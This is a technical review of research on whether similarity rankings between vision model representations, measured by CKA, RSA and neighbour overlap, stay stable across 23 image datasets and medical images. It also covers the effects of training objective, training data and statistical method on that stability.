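If the scores were noisy, the consistency would be low even for two samples of the same photographs. Using more images reduces the noise, but CKA requires a table comparing every image with every other, so the computation grows quickly. The table has 100 million entries for 10,000 images and would have more than a trillion for all 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k.

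Ciernik and colleagues looked for the smallest sample that gave stable scores. They drew 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and checked how much the scores changed from each sample size to the next. Most versions of CKA, including the linear one, were stable by 10 images per category, or 10,000 in total. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel ($\sigma=0.2$) needed 30,000 images.

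They then drew 500 random subsets of ImageNet-1k at these sizes and recomputed the scores for six models, which covered all three training objectives and both kinds of architecture. Linear CKA was stable for all 15 pairs. The narrow RBF scores varied slightly more, even though they were computed on three times as many images, presumably because an image's close neighbours change from sample to sample.

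After these checks, Ciernik and colleagues used at most 10,000 images per dataset for linear CKA and 30,000 for narrow RBF CKA. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between large datasets, but it may matter more for small ones. The standard training split of Flowers, for example, has only 1,020 images, about as many as the smallest ImageNet sample, and the scores had not stabilized at that size.

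### Pairs in the middle vary most

The scores themselves often changed a lot between datasets. One group of mostly supervised models looked very similar to one another on Pets and much less similar on ImageNet-1k.

Ciernik and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of each model pair's 23 similarity scores. Plotting the standard deviation against the mean gave an inverted U. Scores varied more for pairs with intermediate average similarity than for pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average.

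Part of this pattern could be an artefact of the scale. CKA can't go above 1, so a pair that averages 0.95 has little room to vary. Ciernik and colleagues tested for this by applying arccos and tan, which stretch the top of the scale. At a score of 0.95, both make small differences about three times as large. If the ceiling had caused the low variation among very similar pairs, stretching the scale should have flattened the inverted U, but the U became more pronounced. The test is less informative about very dissimilar pairs because neither function stretches the scale near 0, where CKA has a floor. That floor may still explain why those pairs vary so little.

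Each model pair's mean similarity under linear CKA correlated strongly with its mean under narrow RBF CKA and under RSA, but the measures agreed less about consistency. Ciernik and colleagues calculated consistency with each measure for many combinations of datasets and model groups. The values from linear CKA were closely related to those from RBF CKA with $\sigma=0.4$, but only moderately related to those from RSA. The relationship between linear and RBF CKA was much weaker when $\sigma$ was 0.2. A ranking can therefore be more stable for the broad layout of the images than for their close neighbours, or the other way round.

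### The order carries over better than the scores

Across all 253 pairs of datasets, the mean consistency was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the mean gives 0.57, so scores on one dataset typically account for slightly more than half of the variance in scores on another.

It may be easier to think about swaps. Pick two of the 2,016 model pairs at random and note which scores higher on dataset $A$. If the scores on $A$ and $B$ follow a joint normal distribution, the probability that the same one scores higher on $B$ is

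$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The chance that two model pairs keep the same order on a second dataset is 77% at the mean correlation of $r=0.756$, compared with 50% if the datasets were unrelated. It is 72% at one standard deviation below the mean ($r=0.63$) and 84% at one standard deviation above ($r=0.88$). These figures are approximate because real CKA scores are not exactly normally distributed. Most of the pairs that switch order would have nearly equal scores.

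Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", but they also call the ordering of the pairs "largely consistent". Both can be true because the first statement is about the values of the scores and the second is about their order. For example, if two models have a similarity of 0.6 on ImageNet-1k, and that is high compared with other pairs, their similarity on tissue slides will probably be above average too, but it may not be close to 0.6.

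I would put more weight on the second statement for questions about ranking, but "largely" is true only on average.

 The average hides large differences between datasets.

### Which datasets agree with which

Consistency was higher within a dataset category than between categories, and highest among the natural multi-domain datasets. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that datasets are consistent with each other when their images share visual features. Caltech-101, STL-10, Country211, Pets and the three Breeds datasets all contain natural objects and scenes, often with the object in the centre. Consistency was also especially high between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perhaps because both consist of low-resolution images.

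Some of this agreement is weaker evidence that rankings carry over, because the Breeds datasets are subsets of ImageNet and so share a source with ImageNet-1k and with one another. Comparing rankings across these four datasets is closer to resampling the same data than to testing on new data.

The similarity rankings on FGVC Aircraft, PatchCamelyon and Diabetic Retinopathy differed from those on almost all the other datasets. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the three datasets' unusual visual structure. The two medical datasets also look different from each other, so there is no reason to expect them to share a ranking. The ranking on ImageNet-1k was inconsistent too, though less so, and mainly with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All three contain everyday animals and objects, which suggests that similar subject matter is not enough to produce similar rankings when the images differ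 in other ways, such as resolution.

The mean of 0.756 therefore depends on the mix of datasets and is not an estimate for image datasets in general. Ten of the 23 are natural multi-domain datasets, whose rankings tend to agree. The three outliers appear in 63 of the 253 dataset pairs, so leaving them out would raise the mean, and adding more datasets like them would lower it.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) suggests why datasets with many categories might produce similar rankings. When the images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two models separate those categories, which any competent classifier does. On such images, the lowest-capacity models in its comparison were the most similar. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the broad categories and revealed differences between architectures on individual images.

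If this is right, two multi-domain datasets can give similar rankings because both mainly test how models separate broad categories, and the ranking could change on a dataset with only one broad category. FGVC Aircraft fits this account. Pets fits it less well, because its ranking agreed with those from the multi-domain datasets even though it contains only cats and dogs, possibly because ImageNet-1k includes many dog breeds, so models trained on it have already learned to treat breeds as separate categories.

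### Smaller changes to the images

The earlier *Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It compared models on images unlike their training data and on narrow parts of the training distribution, such as a single class, using measures that included CKA and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance rotates one model's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. The scores changed, but comparisons between them, such as whether model A is more similar to B than C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets".

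This is compatible with a mean consistency of 0.756 because the two studies differ in scope. Brown and colleagues studied only a few models and started from their training data, while Ciernik and colleagues used 64 models and included datasets with little connection to the models' training, such as retinal photographs. The word "reasonable" also leaves room for variation between datasets. Klabunde and colleagues, summarising the earlier study, report that similarity on familiar data correlated significantly with similarity on shifted data, but that the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the dataset. Both studies found that scores change more than their order does, and that some datasets preserve the order much better than others.

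The choice of layer may also matter. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared convolutional networks that were trained on ImageNet and differed only in their random starting weights. On 17 sets of images unlike the training data, the networks' early layers remained closely aligned with each other, while deeper layers diverged in proportion to the size of the shift from the training data. This result concerns the level of similarity, not the ranking, but it suggests that new images could change the ranking most in the layers near the output, which Ciernik and colleagues compared.

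### Agreement between predictions

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied a similar question about model outputs in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. For many pairs of classifiers, they measured the share of images to which both give the same label, once on images like the training data and once on shifted images. They used 50 models for ImageNet and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. They then applied a probit transformation, which stretches differences near 0 and 1 but preserves the order, and fitted a straight line through the results.

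The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance that the line explains, for agreement between classifiers and for their accuracy.

| Shifted images | Agreement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images collected to match CIFAR-10) | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another such collection) | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| ImageNetV2 (new images collected to match ImageNet) | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 0.995 |
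| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 0.738 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.226 | 0.263 |

On the first six shifts, the order of the pairs hardly changed. An $R^2$ of 0.974 corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, far above the 0.756 that Ciernik and colleagues found for representations. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, the correlations were only about 0.65 and 0.48. The Camelyon17 result is surprising because the classifiers were trained on tissue slides and the shifted images were also tissue slides, from a different hospital.

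There are two reasons not to read the first six results as evidence that representations keep their ranking. First, two classifiers can only agree on a label if they choose from the same set of labels, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 has no label for a tulip, so Baek and colleagues had to use shifts that kept the categories the same. Second, these shifts are much smaller than the difference between, say, ImageNet-1k and PatchCamelyon.

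Agreement also depends directly on accuracy, a confound that Klabunde and colleagues point out for measures of output similarity in general. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, while two that are right 60% of the time might agree on as few as 20%. If the order of models by accuracy carries over, much of the order of pairs by agreement will too. The table fits this, since agreement was predictable where accuracy was, and the two became much less predictable together. High accuracy does not guarantee similar representations, because two perfectly accurate models can represent the same images quite differently.

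### Pearson correlation is not a rank correlation

Ciernik and colleagues interpret a high Pearson correlation as a sign that the order of model pairs carries over. This is usually reasonable, but the Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and a few extreme scores can dominate it. Here is an invented example with five model pairs:

| Model pair | Score on dataset A | Score on dataset B |
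| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99, although the order of the last four pairs is reversed. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each score with its rank, is 0. Conversely, if the order is identical but the scores on one dataset bunch up near 1, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is lower. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which compares similarity tables for benchmark questions, reports both statistics for this reason.

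With 2,016 pairs, no single pair can have that much influence. But the inverted U has the same general shape as the example, with steady scores at the extremes and more movement in the middle. Mid-range pairs could therefore change order more than Pearson correlations of about 0.756 suggest. Ciernik and colleagues' version of RSA uses Spearman correlation to compare two models' distances between images, but they use Pearson to compare the resulting scores between datasets.

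Other statistics measure more specific aspects of order. *The Post-GCN Decade Revisited* (2026) uses Spearman correlation, Kendall correlation and top-k overlap to compare rankings of graph-learning models by performance. Kendall correlation is the share of comparisons that keep their order minus the share that swap. In the example, the four comparisons involving pair 1 keep their order and the other six swap, so the correlation is −0.2. Top-k overlap is the number of items in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. The top two are pairs 1 and 2 on dataset A and pairs 1 and 5 on dataset B, so the overlap is 1/3. Top-k overlap may be the most useful of the three for someone who only wants to know which models are most alike.

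### 2,016 pairs, but only 64 models

The 2,016 scores are not independent, because each model appears in 63 pairs. If one model handles tissue slides unusually, 63 scores can shift together. This makes it less certain what the figure would be for other models, though it doesn't make 0.756 wrong for these 64.

For a single pair of datasets with a correlation of 0.756, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.01 if the 2,016 model pairs are counted as independent observations, and about 0.05 if only the 64 models are. The larger figure is probably the better guide, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Resampling whole models, along with all their pairs, would give a more reliable estimate than resampling the pairs one by one.

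RSA has the same difficulty, because many entries in a model's table of distances involve the same image. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) handles this with a *whitened* Pearson correlation, which discounts the variation that the entries are estimated to share. Ciernik and colleagues use ordinary correlations without correcting for shared models.

Some of the 64 models also belong to the same family, including five sizes of EfficientNet, four of DINOv2, and both VGG16 and VGG19. If models in the same family are similar on every dataset, their pairs will stay near the top of every ranking. This raises the consistency without showing much about how less closely related models compare.

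The 253 correlations overlap too, because each dataset contributes to 22 of them. The standard deviation of 0.124 describes how much consistency varies across pairs of datasets, not the margin of error for the mean.

### Consistency depends on how widely the scores spread

Even if the scores move by the same amount between datasets, the consistency can be high for one group of models and low for another. A simple model shows why. Suppose the score of model pair $p$ on dataset $A$ is

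$$s_A(p)=m_A+T(p)+D_A(p)$$

Here $m_A$ is the overall level on that dataset, $T(p)$ is a stable part that stays with the pair on every dataset, and $D_A(p)$ is a part specific to the dataset. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of the stable part over model pairs and $d$ that of the dataset-specific part. If the parts are all uncorrelated, the scores on two datasets have covariance $t^2$, and each set of scores has variance $t^2+d^2$. The consistency is therefore

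$$r=\frac{t^2}{t^2+d^2}$$

Suppose two groups of models both have $d=0.05$. A varied group with $t=0.15$ has a consistency of $0.0225/0.025=0.90$, while a more uniform group with $t=0.05$ has a consistency of $0.0025/0.005=0.50$. Changing the dataset moves the scores by the same amount in both groups, but in the uniform group that is enough to reorder many pairs. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real models.

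Low consistency can therefore mean that the scores change a lot between datasets or that the pairs were nearly tied. The difference matters when comparing groups of models, such as those with different training objectives. The correlation shows whether a ranking is reliable, whatever the cause, but you also need the spread of a group's scores to tell whether its representations respond strongly to a change of images.

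Real scores don't fit the formula exactly. Because of the inverted U, $d$ is larger for some pairs than for others. The dataset-specific parts can also be correlated, for example if two datasets both vary mainly in colour. If their covariance is $c$, the consistency becomes $(t^2+c)/(t^2+d^2)$. With $t=d=0.05$ and $c$ equal to half of $d^2$, it rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Such correlation is one possible reason why datasets in the same category agree more closely.

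The average over 64 varied models may be too optimistic for someone choosing among a few similar ones. Under the formula, a consistency of 0.756 means $t$ is about 1.8 times $d$. If the models on a shortlist differ only half as much, so that $t$ halves while $d$ stays the same, the consistency falls to 0.44.

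## How the training objective predicts consistency

The mean consistency of 0.756 covers every kind of model pair, but similarity rankings are much more stable across datasets for some kinds than for others. Ciernik and colleagues grouped the 64 models by training objective, architecture, size and training data, then recalculated consistency within and between groups. The training objective made the biggest difference.

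With linear CKA, the 190 pairs of self-supervised models were the most consistent. Self-supervised models also had relatively stable similarities to supervised and image-text models. The 420 pairs that combine an image-text model with a supervised one were the least consistent. Among pairs with the same objective, the 435 supervised pairs were less consistent than the 91 image-text pairs. Ciernik and colleagues show each result as a box plot of 253 correlations, which makes the order of the groups clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

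### Similar models can have an unstable ranking

Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data, but their ranking was less stable than that of the self-supervised models. Similarity is about how high the scores are, while consistency is about whether the differences between scores persist. Here is an invented example with three pairs of each kind:

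| Model pair | Score on photographs | Score on satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| image-text 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| image-text 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| image-text 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| self-supervised 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| self-supervised 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| self-supervised 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The image-text pairs score much higher on average, but their order reverses, so their consistency is −1. The self-supervised pairs have a consistency of 1, even though every score falls by 0.10. Real image-text models were far more stable than those in this example.

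If all the models in a group are very similar on the data you care about, it may not matter much which one you pick. If their similarity ranking is consistent, you can compare them on one dataset and expect roughly the same result on another.

### Where the groups differ most

The groups also differ in which datasets disrupt their rankings. For self-supervised pairs, consistency was high across most of the 23 datasets, with FGVC Aircraft the main exception. Their consistency differed little between datasets covering many kinds of object and those covering only one.

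Pairs of an image-text model and a supervised model were much more sensitive to the choice of dataset. Their similarity ranking carried over fairly well between multi-domain datasets such as Caltech-101 and STL-10, but poorly from multi-domain to single-domain datasets. Pascal VOC 2007 was an outlier among the multi-domain datasets when Ciernik and colleagues compared it with ImageNet-1k and its subsets. They suggest this is because the benchmark crops each Pascal image tightly around one object, which removes the background and makes the dataset behave more like a single-domain one.

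They also separated the 16 natural datasets from the seven specialised and structured ones. The training objective remained the most important attribute in both sets. But the consistency between image-text and supervised models had a lower median and varied more on the natural datasets, which is surprising because natural photographs are closer to most of these models' training data. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised models represent familiar photographs by features tied to class labels, while image-text models use richer features tied to language. On unfamiliar images, both may rely on more general features.

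### Architecture, size and training data

Architecture had little effect. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, and pairs that combined the two were slightly less so.

Models of similar size were more consistent with one another than models of very different sizes. The training objective may explain some of this, because size and objective are correlated in the sample. Only one of the 32 models with fewer than 100 million parameters is an image-text model, compared with seven of the ten models with more than 400 million. Comparing the smallest models with the largest therefore mostly means comparing supervised and self-supervised models with image-text models.

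The effect of training data is even harder to isolate. Consistency was low and variable between models trained on ImageNet-21k (an extended ImageNet with about 21,000 categories) and models trained on much larger collections. But all the ImageNet-21k models are supervised and most of the others are image-text models, so this largely repeats the comparison between supervised and image-text models, which had the lowest consistency. Models trained on ImageNet-1k, both supervised and self-supervised, did not show the same pattern. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters less than the objective, at least among models trained on large and varied collections.

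In two-dimensional maps of model similarity, models with the same training objective formed clusters on ImageNet-1k, Flowers and PatchCamelyon. Neither architecture nor size produced obvious clusters.

### Six anchor models

To control for architecture and size, Ciernik and colleagues chose six "anchor" models, one for each combination of three objectives and two architectures:

| Architecture | Image-text | Self-supervised | Supervised |
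| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | OpenCLIP RN50 | SimCLR RN50 | ResNet-50 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | OpenCLIP ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-L | ViT-L |

OpenCLIP is an open-source collection of CLIP-style models, and SimCLR is a self-supervised method that trains a network to match altered versions of the same image.

They computed each anchor's similarity to every model in a group, such as the 30 supervised models, and checked whether those similarities kept their order from one dataset to another. This tests, for example, whether the models most similar to a particular SimCLR network on photographs are also the most similar to it on tissue slides.

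With linear CKA, every anchor had its most stable similarities with self-supervised models, even when the anchor was a supervised or image-text model. Consistency was weak between supervised and image-text models, whichever served as the anchor. The pattern was much the same for both architectures.

This makes it unlikely that the main result comes from one group having more transformers or larger models. The control is incomplete, though, because it matches the anchors but not the groups they are compared with. It also doesn't control for training data. SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet-1k, but DINOv2 and OpenCLIP RN50 were trained on much larger datasets.

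The anchor result also does not explain why the self-supervised group is so consistent. With a supervised ResNet-50 as the anchor, the ranking of self-supervised models is more stable than the ranking of other supervised models, so the effect depends on the models ranked as well as on the anchor. Self-supervised representations may respond more steadily to a change of images, or the self-supervised models may differ so much from one another that a change of images rarely reorders them.

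### What changes with the similarity measure

The results so far use linear CKA. RSA, which also emphasises the broad layout of the images, gave the same main pattern.

Under RBF CKA with a narrow kernel ($\sigma=0.2$), which is more sensitive to close neighbours, the training objective was still a main influence on consistency, and architecture and size still mattered less. But supervised pairs were more consistent than image-text pairs, whereas under linear CKA they were less consistent. The local similarities of the image-text anchors also varied a lot between datasets, whichever group they were compared with.

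The order of two training-data groups also reversed. Pairs of ImageNet-1k models were more consistent than pairs of ImageNet-21k models under linear CKA, but less consistent under narrow RBF CKA. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-21k's finer categories. It has 21,843 classes, and 76.71% of them have no subcategories in WordNet (the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories), compared with 65% for ImageNet-1k. A model needs detailed features to separate such fine categories, and these features affect which images are close neighbours.

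This explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ in training objective as well as labels. The ImageNet-1k group includes 16 self-supervised models, while the ImageNet-21k group has none. These models may account for the ImageNet-1k group's advantage under linear CKA, but they make that group's disadvantage under narrow RBF CKA harder to explain, unless fine categories do help.

The claim that self-supervised models have the most consistent similarities is therefore reasonably robust to the choice of measure, but whether supervised or image-text models come second depends on the measure used.

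### Is the objective the cause?

Ciernik and colleagues compared models that other people had already trained. Nobody assigned the objectives at random, and they overlap heavily with the training data:

| Training data | Supervised | Self-supervised | Image-text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| collections of 142 to 700 million images | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| collections of billions of image-text pairs | 0 | 0 | 7 |

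No image-text model shares a training dataset with a supervised model, so the low consistency between these groups could come from the objective, the training images, or both. Reanalyzing these 64 models cannot fully separate the two effects.

The comparison between self-supervised and supervised models is stronger because 16 of the 20 self-supervised models and most of the supervised ones were trained on ImageNet-1k. Different training images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between these groups. Only the supervised models were trained with labels, but that is part of the difference in objective.

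The categories also don't fully separate the training objectives. The supervised group includes four BEiT models, which are trained first on a self-supervised task (predicting hidden parts of an image) and only later with labels.

Image-text pairs have scores in a narrow, high range, which could also account for much of their lower consistency, according to the earlier formula.

This explanation is less convincing for the supervised models. The group of mostly supervised models that looked alike on Pets but much less alike on ImageNet-1k had some of the most variable similarity scores in the whole sample. Supervised and image-text pairs may therefore be less consistent than self-supervised pairs for different reasons. Reporting how widely the scores spread within each group, and how much they change between datasets, would help settle this without training new models.

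### Narrower training data, more consistent rankings

Ciernik and colleagues ran a small experiment that held the objective fixed and varied the training data. They took two supervised versions of each of four convolutional architectures (AlexNet, DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), one trained on ImageNet-1k and the other trained to classify scenes in Places365. They then measured consistency on the same 23 datasets.

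The networks trained on Places365 were more consistent with one another than those trained on ImageNet-1k. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a narrower subject leaves fewer good solutions, which makes the relations between networks more similar. ImageNet's variety may allow supervised networks more solutions, including shortcuts that work only on some images. They caution that the Places365 networks may be more consistent because they converged on a specialised solution rather than a general representation of the world.

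This shows that training data can matter even when the objective doesn't change, but the experiment is too small to determine how much. Four networks form only six pairs, so each correlation is computed from six points. If the points were independent, a correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.97. But each network appears in three of the six pairs, so the points are not independent, and a single unusual network could have a large effect. For example, if AlexNet, the oldest of the four designs, differed more from the others after training on Places365 than after training on ImageNet, that alone could make the ranking more stable.

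Averaging over 253 pairs of datasets doesn't solve this problem, because every correlation uses the same few networks. The two sets of weights also came from different sources, so training details may have differed as well as the images.

### Three possible explanations

Ciernik and colleagues offer three explanations for the consistency of self-supervised models, and their experiments do not decide between them.

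The first proposed explanation is that supervised and image-text models learn features tied to particular categories. These features may be of little use on images that don't contain those categories, which would change how similar the models are to one another. Self-supervised models don't have to learn explicit categories, and their features may suit a wider range of images.

The results for image-text and supervised models on multi-domain datasets fit this account, because their similarity ranking is most consistent across datasets when the images contain many familiar categories. Two other results fit it less well. Consistency between these groups was higher on specialised and structured images than on natural ones, although the specialised images are the least related to the training categories. Networks trained only on the scene categories of Places365 were also more consistent than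 networks trained on the broader categories of ImageNet.

Researchers could test directly whether category-bound features cause the instability by training the same architecture on the same images with different labels, such as ten broad categories, a thousand ordinary ones, or none, and comparing representations from the same layer. If these features are the cause, consistency should change with the labels. Researchers have done controlled training runs on medical images, but this test also needs enough models per objective to give a meaningful ranking.

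The second explanation is the choice of layer. Ciernik and colleagues note that the layers they used for self-supervised models may be further from the training task than those they used for the other models. For a ResNet-50, they took the average-pooling layer whether the network was supervised or self-supervised. In the supervised network, one layer separates it from the predicted labels. In SimCLR, it is followed during training by a small extra network, which users normally discard afterwards. For 12 of the 14 image-text models, they used the output of the image encoder, which is compared directly with the caption during training.

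This would matter if layers close to the task are more sensitive to a change of images. Kapoor and colleagues found that later layers of convolutional networks diverge more on unfamiliar images, which suggests they may be, although the finding concerns how similar the networks are, not the order of pairs. A fairly easy test would be to take representations from earlier layers of the supervised and image-text models, and from the discarded part of the self-supervised models where it is still available, and see whether the gap in consistency shrinks.

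The third explanation is that self-supervised tasks are unusually varied. Some of the 20 models learned to match altered versions of an image, some to fill in hidden parts, one to predict an image's rotation (RotNet) and one to put shuffled tiles back in order (Jigsaw). Models trained on such different tasks may differ so clearly that changing the dataset rarely changes their similarity ranking. This is the spread argument again, and it would also explain why every anchor had the most stable similarities with this group.

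You could test this on the six self-supervised ResNet-50s that learned from ImageNet-1k by broadly similar methods of matching altered views (SimCLR, MoCo v2, Barlow Twins, VICReg, SwAV and DINO), which form 15 pairs. If the ranking of these pairs is much less stable than that of the full group, variety is probably a large part of the explanation. If it is just as stable despite a narrow range of scores, self-supervised training itself becomes the more likely cause.

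### What makes models similar in the first place

Other researchers have studied what makes two representations similar, rather than what keeps the ranking of pairs stable. Their results show whether the training objective or the training data has a larger effect on the similarity scores used to rank pairs.

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Vu, Li and colleagues trained pairs of models and varied the share of training data that each pair had in common, while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture the same. CKA generally rose with the overlap, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. The exceptions were some variational autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs), which Vu and colleagues suspect were too small to learn rich representations.

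They varied the overlap between tasks in two ways. One was to change how many categories the two models' training sets shared, which also changed how many images they shared. Greater overlap again usually raised CKA, but ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet became less similar on familiar data as the overlap grew.

The other design is closer to a test of the objective. Both models learned from the same images, from the ColorShapeDigit800K dataset, but their tasks overlapped fully, partly or not at all. CKA increased with task overlap, so what a network learns to predict can affect its similarity to another network even when the images are the same.

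Vu and colleagues compared the effects using mutual information, which here measures how much the degree of overlap reveals about the CKA score:

| What the two models had in common to varying degrees | Mutual information with CKA |
| --- | --- |
| training data | 0.360 |
| task, with identical images | 0.566 |
| task and training data together | 0.747 |

These figures suggest that the task matters more than the data, but they come from different sets of experiments. The middle figure comes from one architecture and one dataset with three levels of overlap, while the other two are averages over several model types. The experiments also used small models and compared only models with the same architecture. In the version accepted at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Vu and colleagues report clear evidence for image and text classification, and weaker trends for language generation.

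Ciernik and colleagues cite a large study of what shapes visual representations in brains and machines (Conwell and colleagues, 2024) as showing that training data is a key driver of similarity between models, potentially more important than architecture, objective or the choice of similarity measure. This doesn't directly contradict their own result, because training data could have the larger effect on how similar models are while the objective has the larger effect on whether their similarity ranking is stable.

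Models trained with different objectives still differ when their training data is the same. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet-1k. They grouped the models into families by architecture and type of training, and measured how well similarity scores separated pairs within a family from pairs in different families. Their statistic, $d'$, is the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores, divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores. It was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA, so the two sets of scores barely overlapped. These values reflect architecture as well as objective, but the measures also reliably separated supervised from self-supervised models with the same type of architecture, especially among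 convolutional networks. The results were qualitatively similar on three other image datasets.

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to a simple account of the training objective's role. They examined 162 vision models, most from the collection Conwell and colleagues used, on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they made a table of similarities between the photographs and broke it down into 50 dimensions, each assigning a weight to every photograph. One dimension might give high weights to animals, another to red things. They then scored each dimension's *universality*, or how closely it matched a dimension in each of the other models on average.

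Their controlled comparisons gave mixed results:

| What varied | Models | Effect on universality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| architecture, with ImageNet-1k classification fixed | 64 | not significant ($p=0.33$) |
| visual task, with ResNet-50 and training images fixed | 23 | strong ($p<0.001$) |
| self-supervised method, with ResNet-50 and ImageNet fixed | 10 | large but not significant ($p=0.065$) |
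| self-supervised, image-text or combined training, with the same image collection | 9 | not significant ($p=0.43$) |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with matched architecture families | 12 | not significant ($p>0.99$) |

Mahner and colleagues fairly conclude that no single factor accounts for universality across all their comparisons. But when they varied only the visual task the networks were trained on, differences between types of task accounted for about 60% of the variance in universality. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and networks trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least universal ones. But all of these networks had low universality compared with the full set, so the result may not extend to general-purpose models.

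The comparison of self-supervised with image-text training is the most relevant to Ciernik and colleagues' work because it separates the effect of the objective from that of the training data. All the models were trained on YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs, with SimCLR, CLIP or SLIP, which combines the two. The CLIP models had somewhat less universal dimensions, but the difference was not significant. With only nine models, this is weak evidence that the objectives are equivalent. Nine models are also too few for a useful test of similarity consistency, since an even split would give three models, and so three pairs, for each objective.

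In another comparison, seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different web-scale training datasets varied less in universality than seven models drawn at random. The choice of web-scale dataset may therefore matter little once the objective and architecture are fixed. The comparison doesn't show whether this holds for image-text models trained on data as different as ImageNet.

Universality also held up fairly well when the images changed. Mahner and colleagues replaced the original photographs, which show objects prominently, with ObjectNet pictures of objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The models' universality scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.81. These scores measure how much each model shares with all the others, so their ranking could stay stable even if many individual pairs changed places in a ranking of pairs. Both image sets also consist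 of everyday objects. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, likewise used natural images and found a shared set of dimensions across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Neither result shows whether models would share the same dimensions on tissue slides or other images very different from everyday photographs.

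## Medical and astronomical images

Ciernik and colleagues used 23 datasets, only two of them medical, and the rankings on both differed from those on almost all the others. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public models on five kinds of medical image. They also trained 101 models, varying the objective, the random seed and other factors, to find out what makes two models agree.

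### Eighteen public models

The 18 models are foundation models, which a developer trains once on a large image collection and others then use unchanged to turn images into representations. Researchers fit diagnostic classifiers on those representations, so it matters whether a replacement model represents the same images in the same way. The models have between 7 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Some learned from natural images, others from chest radiographs, tissue slides or retinal photographs.

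Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$ on 2,500 images of each kind. Two random sets of neighbours would have an overlap of 0.004. They also used an untrained vision transformer as a baseline for similarity that comes from the raw images.

On chest radiographs, the average overlap was 0.091 between two public models, or less than one shared neighbour in ten, and 0.036 between a public model and the untrained network. For the other kinds of image, the average between public models ranged from 0.091 on mammograms to 0.300 on tissue slides. Public models clearly overlapped more with each other than with the untrained network on every kind of image except retinal photographs.

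Although the scores were low, the order of the 153 model pairs was fairly stable. The Spearman correlation between scores on two kinds of image ranged from 0.620 to 0.904. Two randomly chosen model pairs would therefore keep their order about 72% to 87% of the time, according to the normal approximation used earlier for Pearson correlations, adapted to ranks. This range includes the 77% implied by the mean consistency of 0.756 on general image datasets.

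Shared training recipes or starting weights probably account for some of this stability. The most similar pair for every kind of image had one or the other in common. UNI and Phikon-v2, both trained on tissue slides with the DINOv2 recipe, were among the five closest pairs on four of the five kinds of image. Their overlap was 0.603 on tissue slides and 0.245 on chest radiographs, which neither had trained on. The image encoder of LLaVA-Med, a medical chatbot, has the same weights as a version of CLIP. Eight of the 18 models use the DINOv2 recipe, so 28 of the 153 pairs share it.

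TorchXRayVision, the only public model trained on labels, had the lowest average overlap with the other models on everything except chest radiographs, its own training domain, where it ranked fourth from the bottom. As with the model families in the general image study, pairs that stay near the top or bottom raise the correlation, so the order of unrelated models is likely to be less stable than the correlations of 0.620 to 0.904 suggest.

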